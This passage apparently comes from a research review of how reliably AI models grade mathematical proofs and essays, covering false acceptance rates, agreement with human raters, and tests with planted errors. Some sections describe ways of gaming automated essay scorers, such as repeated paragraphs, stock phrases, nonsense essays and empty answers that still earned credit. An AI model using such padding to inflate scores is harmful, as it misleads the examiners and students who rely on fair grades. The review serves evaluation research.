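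The test does not fully support that conclusion, because the experts graded only with the original scheme. A grader that followed the stricter scheme perfectly might have agreed with them less. The error rates also moved as expected with the stricter scheme. GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, while its false rejection rate rose from about 9% to 11.0%. DeepSeek-V3's false acceptance rate fell from 39.6% to 35.1%, and its false rejection rate rose from 12.3% to 16.1%. Llama 4 Maverick hardly changed and still passed 72.1% of the flawed proofs.

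Under the stricter scheme, the graders therefore accepted fewer flawed proofs but rejected more sound ones, and became no better at telling the two apart. Both schemes were long and specific to each problem, so the comparison cannot show how the graders would do without a scheme.

### Self-preference and typesetting

A grader might also favour proofs by models from its own developer. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated this effect after adjusting for the experts' scores and each grader's general strictness. It ranged from −0.014 for DeepSeek to +0.033 for Gemini on the scale from 0 to 1, far too small to explain the false acceptances. But the result is weak evidence about models that check their own work, because most of these pairs were different models from one developer, such as Claude Opus 4.5 grading Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only Gemini 3 Pro graded its own proofs, and Gemini was the only family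 with a positive effect.

The density of LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, in a proof had a correlation of 0.17 with Qwen 2.5 Max's scores and 0.16 with Llama 4 Maverick's, but almost none with GPT-5.2 Pro's. The first two graders probably respond to appearance, because if denser proofs were better, GPT-5.2 Pro's scores should have risen with density too. But a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores, so typesetting cannot be the main reason these two graders pass so many flawed proofs.

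### What the graders missed

Some of the false acceptances were serious. One algebra problem in QEDBench asked for a proof of a false statement. One solver's proof relied on the false claim that K[x,y], the ring of polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain, meaning that every ideal in it has a single generator. The experts gave this proof 0, but nearly every AI grader gave the proofs of this statement 0.9. The grading instructions may partly explain these scores, because they required the graders to rely exclusively on the marking scheme, and a scheme for a false theorem may well be written as if the theorem were true.

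In other cases the graders found the error and still gave generous marks. GPT-5.2 Pro identified that a function in an analysis proof met only half of the problem's requirements, and gave the proof 0.5. When a solver's output was only the problem statement and an error message, GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.25 or 0.5. These scores are below the pass mark, but they show the same generosity towards bad proofs as the graders' scores on competition problems.

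One of Gonzalez and colleagues' examples is less convincing. A problem asked for a proof that two conditions are equivalent to a network having a unique minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. Part of the claim is false. One solution refuted it and argued that the second condition alone is equivalent to uniqueness. DeepSeek-V3 gave this solution 0.75, deducting points because it didn't prove the original claim. Gonzalez and colleagues present the deduction as a penalty for a correct insight. But an expert gave only 0.25 to GPT-5 Pro's solution, which fits the same description, because its replacement claim is also false. If DeepSeek-V3 graded this solution, the score it gave was too high.

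### Student proofs: when graders are too harsh

QEDBench's proofs were all written by models. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared an AI grader with teaching assistants on proofs by students in an undergraduate computer science course. The 30 submissions answered a hard homework question with five parts, most of which depended on earlier ones. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and the AI grader each graded every submission by choosing an item from the marking scheme. The AI grader used three copies of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, all of which had the instructor's solution. Two copies graded independently, and the third chose the better result.

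The table shows how often each pair of graders chose the same item for the quality of the solution.

| Part | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and AI | Undergraduate and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.67% | 100% | 96.67% |
| B | 100% | 73.33% | 73.33% |
| C | 73.33% | 63.33% | 63.33% |
| D | 70.00% | 66.67% | 46.67% |
| E | 93.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| All parts | 86.67% | 67.33% | 62.67% |

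The overall gap comes mostly from parts B and E, where the AI grader disagreed with the graduate assistants even though the human graders almost always agreed with each other. On parts C and D, where the human graders also disagreed among themselves, the AI grader agreed with the graduate assistants nearly as often as the undergraduates did.

When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often overlooked an error. The AI grader's disagreements had different causes, and Mahinpei and colleagues describe three:

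- **Severity of errors.** The grader often found a real mistake but chose a lower item than the assistants did, because it treated a minor error as a major one.
- **Demand for explicit steps.** It marked students down for skipping steps, even where the course's conventions allowed them to.
- **Unfamiliar approaches.** It sometimes compared a submission directly with the instructor's solution and gave a lower mark if the student had used a very different method.

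Disagreement over severity is partly a matter of taste, and a grader that knew the course's conventions might stop penalising skipped steps. But marking down a valid proof for using a different method is wrong by any standard. Reference solutions can cause this error by leading a grader to treat one correct method as the only one, although they reduced over-scoring on competition proofs.

This was a single course and a small model, but newer models can also be too harsh. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) tested six configurations, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. In preliminary runs, the graders sometimes deducted too much and missed valid partial reasoning, so the researchers added a more lenient grading policy.

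Results on calculus, which involves more computation and less proof, are mixed. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, found strong agreement with teaching assistants at the University of California, Irvine. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, found only moderate agreement between GPT-5 and teaching assistants on a large first-year exam. GPT-5 reached human-level accuracy only when a filter sent about 70% of the items to human graders.

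The graders may err in opposite directions on student and model proofs because the two are written differently. A student who understands an argument may write it clumsily and leave out steps, while a model that has no valid argument usually still writes a proof that reads smoothly and looks complete. A grader that judges partly by how complete a proof looks will be too harsh on the student and too lenient on the model. This is only a guess, since none of these studies gave the same graders both kinds of proof.

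### Agreeableness bias

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agreeableness bias" for graders that reliably confirm correct work but miss most incorrect work. The study tested graders on comments about code rather than on proofs. Models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments written by six of the models. Most graders confirmed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

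Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the graders catch invalid comments, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid and a program that accepts every comment would score 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but confirmed the fewest valid ones (83.8%), which gives it an overall accuracy of only about 82%. All 14 graders missed the same quarter or so of the invalid comments, which suggests that different models share blind spots.

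Gonzalez and colleagues cite this result as an example of the failure they found in QEDBench. Llama 4 Maverick's 74.8% fits that pattern, but GPT-5.2 Pro rejected 62% of the flawed proofs, a far larger share than most of Jain and colleagues' graders caught. The graders that were too harsh on students do not fit the pattern. Agreeableness is common, but its strength depends on the model and the task, so a figure measured on one task should not be applied to another.

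### Why the two benchmarks disagree

*The Open Proof Corpus* found GPT-5 level with human judges, while Gonzalez and colleagues conclude from QEDBench that AI graders are not yet reliable enough to check proofs on their own. The findings conflict partly because *The Open Proof Corpus* reports accuracy, whereas the most striking QEDBench figures are false acceptance rates. The accuracy scores are closer than these conclusions suggest, with GPT-5 at 89.3% on the corpus's test proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro at 82% on QEDBench.

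The difference in the share of sound proofs makes the conflict between the two benchmarks worse. In the corpus, 36% of test proofs were sound, against 67.7% in QEDBench. GPT-5.2 Pro would score only about 73% on the corpus's mix of proofs if it kept its QEDBench error rates. GPT-5's false acceptance rate on the corpus was at most 17%, less than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% on QEDBench. The two benchmarks therefore differ in more than how they count errors.

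**Subject matter** probably explains much of the difference. *The Open Proof Corpus*'s test proofs are mostly at school level. On its undergraduate Putnam proofs, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 83.6%, close to GPT-5.2 Pro's 82% on QEDBench. Most of the Putnam proofs were probably sound, since the best model solved about 83% of the problems. If 70% were sound, a grader with GPT-5.2 Pro's QEDBench error rates would score about 82% on them. GPT-5 could therefore have passed more than a third of the flawed Putnam proofs, but it could also have passed fewer of them and rejected more sound ones.

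**Pass mark.** A proof with a small computational mistake passes under the corpus's pass mark of 5 out of 7 but fails under QEDBench. The difference between a QEDBench score of 0.75, which fails, and 0.9, which passes, can also be very small. One QEDBench problem assumes that every set of exactly half the points in a network has many neighbours. The proof needs the same fact for larger sets, which follows by choosing half the network's points from within the larger set. If a proof omits this step, the grader has to guess what the writer understood. The proof gets 0.9 if the writer clearly had the step in mind, and 0.75 if the writer seems to think that the assumption covers larger sets directly.

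Some of QEDBench's flawed proofs must have been worse than near misses of this kind. The experts' average score was 0.795, and passing proofs scored 0.9 or 1, so the failing ones must have averaged between 0.37 and 0.58. But most of the 38% of flawed proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed could be near misses. Standards also differ between benchmarks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tells its annotators to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it sufficiently, whereas QEDBench's experts let a proof skip whatever a specialist would find trivial.

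**Grader models.** Weaker models explain the worst QEDBench figures. Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 Max and DeepSeek-V3 do not reason at length before they answer, and neither does GPT-4.1, the weakest grader on the corpus. Model weakness does not explain the best figure, GPT-5.2 Pro's 38%, because that model is newer than any grader in the corpus.

**Prompts.** The corpus's graders wrote an analysis before their verdict and followed nearly the same rules as the human judges. One rule was to assume that the model could not prove a step it wrongly called trivial. QEDBench's graders had to return a score with no other text. This probably hurt the models that do not reason before answering, but it should matter less for GPT-5.2 Pro, which does. In runs where the graders could write an analysis, Gonzalez and colleagues found that they often described a serious flaw and then gave a passing or overly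 generous score. They do not report error rates for these runs, so the effect of the prompt is unknown.

The benchmarks also differ in what they compare the graders with. "Human level" in the corpus means the 90.4% agreement between two judges. Gonzalez and colleagues do not report how often their experts agreed before a third decided the score, so it is unclear whether one expert would have done better than 82%. Experts can disagree a good deal on such material. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), people graded model-written proofs for 11 graduate problems in graph theory, and the kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83.

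The two findings are therefore compatible. Subject matter and the pass mark are the most likely reasons for the gap, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes. QEDBench's scores are public, so researchers could recount the false acceptances with the pass mark lowered to 0.75. If GPT-5.2 Pro's rate fell to around 17%, the pass mark would explain most of the difference, but if it stayed near 38%, the harder mathematics would be the more likely cause.

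## Essays: AI scores compared with human raters

Two experienced raters may agree on everything an essay contains and still give it different marks. No fact settles which mark is right, whereas an expert who fails a proof can usually point to a false step that other experts can check. Researchers therefore measure how closely an AI grader agrees with human raters, who often agree only moderately with each other. Some AI graders agree with human raters about as well as another human rater does, and others do no better than chance. A result from one exam or university is a poor guide to results at another, and high agreement is weak evidence that a grader would notice a bad argument.

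### How closely human raters agree

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses the standard model of test scores, in which an essay's true score is the average that a whole population of raters would give it. Each rater's score is this average plus a random error. The true score therefore depends on raters' judgments, so a flaw in the argument that nearly all of them overlook barely lowers it.

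The table shows how closely human raters agree in four settings. The first two rows are Uto's calculations for ASAP and ELLIPSE, public collections that researchers use to test essay graders. ASAP contains school essays. ELLIPSE contains essays by learners of English, with separate scores for six traits such as grammar and cohesion. The psychology figures come from older research that *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) uses as a benchmark. The law figure is from *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers. Kappa is the quadratic weighted kappa defined earlier, and the intraclass correlation extends ordinary correlation to more than two raters.

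| Essays | Measure | Agreement between human raters |
|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP) | Kappa | 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the topic |
| English learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | Kappa | 0.47 to 0.52, depending on the trait |
| Psychology degree work in the UK | Correlation | 0.47 to 0.93, depending on the course unit |
| Law essays, 17 US professors without a scoring guide | Intraclass correlation | 0.58 |

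Disagreement of this size affects real results. In Estonia's school-leaving exam, two raters score every essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of the 7,672 essays needed a third rater, according to Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. Of that year's 96 appeals, 60% led to a higher score.

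Researchers usually compare an AI grader with the average of two raters, which contains less random error than either score alone. Suppose that the two raters' scores have a correlation of r, and that their errors are independent and equally large. Uto's formulas then give the correlation with the average for a perfect grader, whose scores always equal the true score, and for a grader exactly as noisy as one human:

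$$r_{\text{perfect}} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}, \qquad r_{\text{human}} = r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

Kappa has nearly the same limits if the grader's scores also have the right average and spread. On ELLIPSE, where r is about 0.5, the limits are 0.82 and 0.58. An AI grader with a kappa of 0.55 would exceed the 0.50 between the two raters but still be noisier than either of them.

A fixed threshold such as 0.70 can also mislead. A typical human rater would fall below it on ELLIPSE. On the ASAP topic where raters agree best, a grader as good as one human would reach about 0.885, so a grader that barely passed 0.70 would be clearly worse than a human.

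### Sixty-five studies without a typical result

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. They recorded kappas for 38 studies, ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, and correlations for another 22, ranging from 0.05 to 0.91. Most of the kappas were above 0.30, but many were below 0.70. They did not calculate an average, because the studies used different measures and some published only their best result.

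Several things probably contribute to the spread in agreement. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, and agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed marking scheme and example essays, and on standard collections such as ASAP rather than ordinary classroom work. Within a single study, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the collection. Some of the variation comes from unreliable human scores, and some from reporting habits, since computer scientists more often publish their best figure. Li and colleagues stress that these are impressions from reading the studies, and that nobody has systematically separated the causes.

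The studies in the review also tend to use older models and simpler tasks. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22. Fifty-five studies used essays from language teaching, while only seven used essays from subject courses, where raters also judge whether the content is right.

### The same models at three universities

Corsi and colleagues tested directly whether agreement carries over from one setting to another. In March 2026 they had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. Staff had already marked the assignments for the students' degrees. They tried 27 prompts on 153 of the assignments, chose the most accurate prompt for each model, and measured agreement on the other 608. The table gives the kappas.

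| Grader | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.282 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Best combination of the three | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities, so a trial at Cambridge alone would have led to the wrong choice of model for the other two. The combined grader missed the human mark by 8.3 points out of 100 at Manchester Metropolitan and by 5.2 at Cambridge. Only about an eighth of this difference would disappear if the two universities had the same share of work in each degree class.

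The 27 prompts combined three levels of detail in the marking criteria, three ways of correcting for the usual spread of marks, and three scoring procedures. The choice of prompt made a large difference to Gemini's typical error, which ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points, but very little to GPT-5.4's (8.8 to 9.5). No prompt was best for all three models. The best prompt also differed between universities, although the samples for that comparison were small.

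Giving the models the university's full marking criteria helped none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. Marking schemes helped a great deal on competition proofs, but those schemes list the steps of a specific problem, whereas university criteria describe good work in general terms. *SoK* likewise concludes that task-specific criteria do the most to raise agreement on legal answers.

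All three models squeezed their marks towards the middle of the scale. When human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. Work that humans had marked below 50 received 11.6 points too many, and first-class work (70 and above) received 11.9 too few. Telling the models to avoid this did not improve their accuracy.

Some of the compression would appear even with a perfect grader. A very high human mark probably includes some luck, so the true score is usually closer to the average. If two human markers' scores have a correlation of 0.47, the bottom of the published range, essays that a human marked 10 points apart would be 4.7 points apart on average under a perfect grader. With a correlation of 0.7, they would be 7 points apart. The models' scores are only 2.5 to 3 points apart, so unreliable human marks could explain a large part of the compression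 but not all of it.

The same uncertainty affects the finding that the models share their errors. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with 18.8% if their errors had been independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that checking one model's mark with another may reinforce a common bias, and combining the models did not reliably improve on the best single one. But each assignment had only one human mark. If that mark was wrong, three accurate models would all appear to err in the same direction. Measuring how often this happened would require a second, independent human mark.

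### Stable averages, unstable rankings

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest agreement. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored 67 Italian essays three times. The essays, from a master's course in psychology, proposed projects to improve well-being and could earn up to 30 points for coherence, originality, feasibility and relevance. Kappa between the model and human scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.02.

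Each model's average error was very stable across the three runs. Claude's, for example, stayed between 2.9 and 3.0 points. But each model ranked the essays differently from run to run. Gaggioli and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0.33 for three unrelated ones. For the total scores, W was between 0.13 and 0.42, and no model was significantly more consistent than chance. Tied scores may have lowered these figures.

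Claude gave nearly every essay almost full marks. Its scores averaged 29.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6, while the human scores averaged 26.3 with a standard deviation of 2.2. When scores are this close together, tiny changes in them reorder the essays. Under the approximation Uto uses, these differences in average and spread would have kept Claude's kappa below 0.2 even if it had ranked the essays perfectly. The correlations with the human scores were also close to zero, so the models had not ranked the essays correctly either.

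The human scores may partly explain the poor results. Two experts scored each essay, but nobody recorded who gave which score, so we don't know how closely the experts agreed. If they agreed very little, no grader could have matched their scores well.

Newer models are much more consistent when they mark the same work again. When Corsi and colleagues had 165 assignments marked five times, each model gave almost the same marks every time. But the same models agreed only weakly with human markers at Manchester Metropolitan, with a kappa of about 0.3.

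Karjus and colleagues report better results on 1,545 Estonian trial exams. On the ninth-grade essays, GPT-4o and o4-mini came within about 2.7 points of the human average on a 27-point scale, and 67% to 68% of their totals fell within the human range. This range is generous. It runs from the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion to the sum of the higher ones, so it can be wider than the gap between the two raters' totals. Results were worse for the twelfth-grade essays, which GPT-4.1 over-scored by 4.7 points, compared with 1.7 for the ninth-grade essays. Only 36% of its twelfth-grade totals fell within the human range. Prompting it to be less lenient reduced its excess on the twelfth-grade essays to 4.3 points.

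### Good writing and good arguments

Most essay scores depend on grammar, vocabulary and organisation as well as argument, so a grader can agree with raters without following the argument. Suppose a grader has a kappa of 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 6, where scores have a standard deviation of 1.2. Suppose also that 2% of the essays rest on fallacies that the raters noticed but the grader missed, so it scored them two points too high. Its kappa would fall only to about 0.72. That drop is much smaller than the differences between studies, so readers could not detect it from a published kappa.

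Scoring each quality separately helps a little. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models are often harsher than humans on grammar and conventions, and that a very small sample of human scores is often enough to detect this. Detecting bias on higher-order traits, which concern ideas and organisation, typically takes a much larger sample. In the Italian study, the models were most lenient on coherence, which covers logical structure. The average coherence score was 8.3 out of 10 from humans and 9.9 from Gemini.

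Studies that directly test how well models judge arguments find moderate ability at best. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) had 12 downloadable models compare pairs of arguments on logic, rhetoric and contribution to a reasonable discussion. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, agreed with human judgements 52.9% of the time (kappa 0.49).

*ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests on argumentation, found that models are good at recognising ad hominem attacks, which target the speaker instead of the claim, and at identifying warrants, the unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a conclusion. But even the best models struggled to rate the quality of arguments and to reason about them. One model, Qwen3-32b, got stuck in unfinished reasoning on 76% of the quality questions, so some of the failures had little to do with judgement.

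*Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2025) comes closest to testing whether AI graders notice fallacies in student essays. The researchers trained a Llama model on human scores for several skills, one of which was the use of logical fallacies, and examined three of its mistakes on that skill. One essay, about Venus, cited many facts, such as the share of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but contradicted itself in the conclusion. The model scored it too high because it gave too much weight to the number of citations and missed the contradictions. It scored an essay on the Electoral College too low because it gave too much weight to overgeneralisations and too little to the evidence. Three examples are too few to show which mistake is more common.

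In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), human examiners and GPT-4o graded judgments that models had written for a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o's grades differed substantially from the examiners', even though its grading form had a separate entry for logic. The judgments were fluent, but the researchers report that the reasoning was often disjointed and unpersuasive, and warn that such texts may give non-experts a "false sense of legal correctness".

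None of these results is a false acceptance rate. Measuring one would require pairs of equally well-written essays in which only one essay's argument is sound. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used a similar design on scientific papers. It compared edits that undermine the reasoning with edits that change only the language, and concluded that AI reviewers do not detect the faulty reasoning.

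### Nonsense, padding and stock phrases

The first essay-scoring programs, from the 1960s, predicted human scores from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later engines used more features, but a writer could still supply the features without the content. In 2002 Powers and colleagues showed that repeating whole paragraphs raised scores from the commercial engine e-rater, and that phrases such as "in the final analysis" had an outsized effect on scores. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, which turned a few keywords into grammatical but nonsensical essays. Commercial engines gave these essays high scores.

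Repeating text still raises essay scores on some newer systems. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a scorer built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model that developers train on essays with human scores. Duplicating an essay's text raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, also tested padding, on a scorer that uses GPT-5 models, and the scores fell. Their 545 texts were short answers about how to handle situations at work or in a team. The table shows the effect of four kinds of padding.

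| Change to the answer | Average length | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 words | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 words | 2.82 |
| Scenario restated | 96 words | 3.12 |
| Sentence naming the skill under test | 62 words | 3.09 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful | 66 words | 3.28 |

Vocabulary and sentence structure had a small effect on scores. When another model rewrote the answers at about a third-grade reading level, the average score was 2.89, compared with 3.22 at a thirteenth-grade level. The simplest versions were also a little shorter, so they may have lost some content. Matching answers with the wrong question lowered the average to 1.69, but only to 2.38 if the wrong question tested the same skill. Generic remarks about teamwork apparently earn some credit regardless of the question.

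These results are encouraging, but they come from employees of the company that runs the test and from a system designed to ignore writing style. The answers were much shorter than essays, and nobody had searched for the wording that would raise scores most. Other graders are easier to fool. When *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' short answers with empty ones, such as the single word "solution", the grader sometimes gave credit because it filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer. *SoK* concludes that no AI grader that uses marking criteria is yet robust to manipulation.

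Surface features of real essays predict AI marks much better than they predict human marks. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including length, vocabulary and sentence complexity. Together with the university, these explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks and 32% to 36.5% for individual models, but only 11.1% for human marks. Random error makes human marks harder to predict, but correcting for it would raise the human figure only to about 24%, even if marker reliability were as low as 0.47. Both humans and models gave higher marks to longer, more informative work, but sentence complexity predicted only the models' marks. This correlation does not prove that rewriting an essay in longer sentences would raise its score.

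### AI-written essays

Language models might also give higher scores to essays that resemble their own output. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which GPT-4 scored more predictable text higher and AI graders favoured essays by GPT models over human ones. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found the opposite. Human markers gave student and AI-written physics essays nearly the same average, 66.2 and 66.4, but the AI graders scored the AI-written essays lower under nearly all conditions.

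Human raters respond to AI writing in different ways. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), essays by language models scored higher than student essays on a Korean writing rubric. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), admissions staff gave markedly lower scores to essays they thought were very likely AI-written.

These reactions make any comparison with human scores hard to interpret. If raters mark an essay down because they suspect that a model wrote it, an AI grader that ignores authorship will seem to favour AI writing. If raters miss a weak argument because the style is polished, a grader that also misses it will seem unbiased, and its kappa will be higher than that of a grader that detects the weakness.

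## Tests with planted errors and persuasive wording

A grader can agree closely with human raters and still overlook a bad argument. A more direct test is to take a text of known quality, change one thing and check whether the grade changes as it should. A planted error should lower the grade, while a flattering remark to the grader should not change it. In tests so far, AI graders often gave high marks to proofs with planted errors, especially when the proof still looked much like a correct one. Persuasive wording had a smaller effect.

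### What planting an error settles

When researchers plant an error, they know that it is there and where it is, which removes most of the doubt about whether the expert labels are right. They can also choose its type and severity.

Even so, a planted error may not be a real error. In one test in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), a language model changed a single detail in a line of a real proof, for example from "closed interval" to "open interval". Some statements hold for both kinds of interval, so the changed line can still be true, and the paper warns that its data may be noisy. The researchers also gave the graders unaltered proofs. Without that comparison, a grader that reports an error in every proof would look perfect.

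A bigger concern is that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. A model that makes a mistake usually builds on it, and the result may look quite unlike an expert's proof. A planted error often sits in an otherwise sound expert proof, where it may be easier to notice because the next lines contradict it, or harder to notice because everything around it is right. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used only errors that models had made themselves.

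### Trojan-Bench

Ospanov and colleagues built Trojan-Bench from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took a correct solution to each problem and its marking scheme, picked a target grade at random, and added errors that should lower the solution to that grade. The 48 resulting solutions contain 71 errors, most often logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18). A solution loses more points for an error in a fundamental step, because later points depend on that step. Other errors are small, as in the problem about the digits of nᵏ in base 2n, where a solution that never shows that nᵏ has at most k digits loses 1 point of 7.

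Researchers who plant an error in a solution know it is there, but not how many points to deduct for it. Two experts therefore graded every solution independently. The kappa between their grades was 0.76, and the grades differed by 0.62 points on average.

Even with the reference solution and marking scheme, the highest kappa among the 20 AI graders was 0.69, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the researchers averaged 16 of its grades. Without the solution and scheme, the highest was 0.53. The test had only 48 solutions, so the gap between 0.69 and the experts' 0.76 could be due to chance. The models differed more clearly from the experts in the size of their errors. Even the closest AI grader was 1.2 points away from the expert grade on average, about twice the distance between the two experts.

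The table shows results for seven of the graders, using the most common of 16 grades for each solution. A positive bias means the grader was too generous.

| Grader | Kappa with aids | Kappa without aids | Bias with aids | Bias without aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.54 | −1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
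| GPT-5 Mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.33 | +1.38 | +1.58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.79 |

On ProofBench, the same aids had removed o3's upward bias, but here they made six of the seven graders more generous. Kimi and GPT-5 Mini agreed less with the experts with the aids than without them. This is probably because the flawed solutions are edited copies of the reference solution, so they match it and the marking scheme almost line by line. Ospanov and colleagues found that the weaker graders tended to look for whatever each item in the scheme describes, such as the name of a theorem, and award the points without checking that the step was valid.

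### Full marks for steps that rest on an error

One of the six problems involves n people and a circle of at least n cupcakes. Each person gives every cupcake a score of zero or more, and can divide the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes so that each group's scores add up to at least 1. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone gets a total of at least 1 by their own scores.

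The correct proof takes the n groups from one person's division and links each person to every group that is worth at least 1 to them. It then applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for pairing everyone with a different partner. The planted error is to link people to single cupcakes instead of groups.

A small case shows why this ruins the proof. Suppose there are 2n cupcakes and everyone scores each of them ½. Everyone can cut the circle into n pairs worth 1 each, so the problem's condition holds. But no single cupcake is worth 1 to anyone, so the flawed solution has no links and Hall's theorem cannot pair anyone with anything.

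The expert grade for the solution was 0. Gemini 3 Pro, with the reference solution and marking scheme, graded it 16 times and gave it 5.25 points on average, most often 6. It noticed the error and deducted points for the definition of the links, but gave full credit for the two later steps that depend on that definition. GPT-5 Mini graded a solution with the same error and gave it 0.75 points on average without the reference solution and marking scheme, and 5.6 with them. Without them, it called the first step a fatal flaw.

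A second example is less clear-cut than the cupcakes one. In a solution to another problem, an index is off by one, so the induction doesn't work as written. The expert gave 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro gave 7 in all 16 attempts, and in one it mentioned the mistake but called it a typo. Two competent humans might also disagree about whether a solution should lose two points for such a slip.

Graders also over-score proofs with natural errors, as Ma and colleagues found on ProofBench, but they seem to over-score proofs with planted errors more. With both aids, Qwen3.5-27B over-scored the natural proofs in ProofBench by 0.4 points on average and the planted-error solutions in Trojan-Bench by 1.5. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 1.1 and 3.2. The two collections also differ in their problems and their mix of grades, so planting may not explain the whole gap. Still, a grader is probably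 more reliable on ordinary model-written proofs than its Trojan-Bench results suggest.

Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 write a second set of flawed solutions to the same six problems. The graders' kappas were 0.07 higher on average for this set than for the one with errors planted by humans. Researchers who have a model plant the errors, which is much cheaper, may therefore overestimate the graders' reliability.

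### Finding the faulty step

A grader can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. To detect this, researchers ask the grader to locate the error. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked graders to find the first faulty step in 3,400 model-written solutions. They also showed that, on the hardest problems, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 out of 100 on ProcessBench, but only 2.5 on a harder test that Pandit and colleagues made a year later.

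The Hard2Verify test uses 80 recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and a team of 52 annotators judged the steps, with three rounds of review. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average. The 200 solutions contain 1,860 steps, of which 780 were wrong. A step counts as wrong if it contains an error or relies on an earlier error, and a solution counts as sound only if every step is right. The published rates imply that 42 solutions were sound and 158 flawed.

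Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders without giving them reference solutions. The table shows results for six of them, all from runs in which the grader judged every step. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the share of flawed solutions in which the first step the grader marked wrong was in fact the first wrong step.

| Grader | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Flawed solutions accepted | First error found |
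|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 51.3% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 4.9% | 24.1% | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% | 79.7% | 6.3% |
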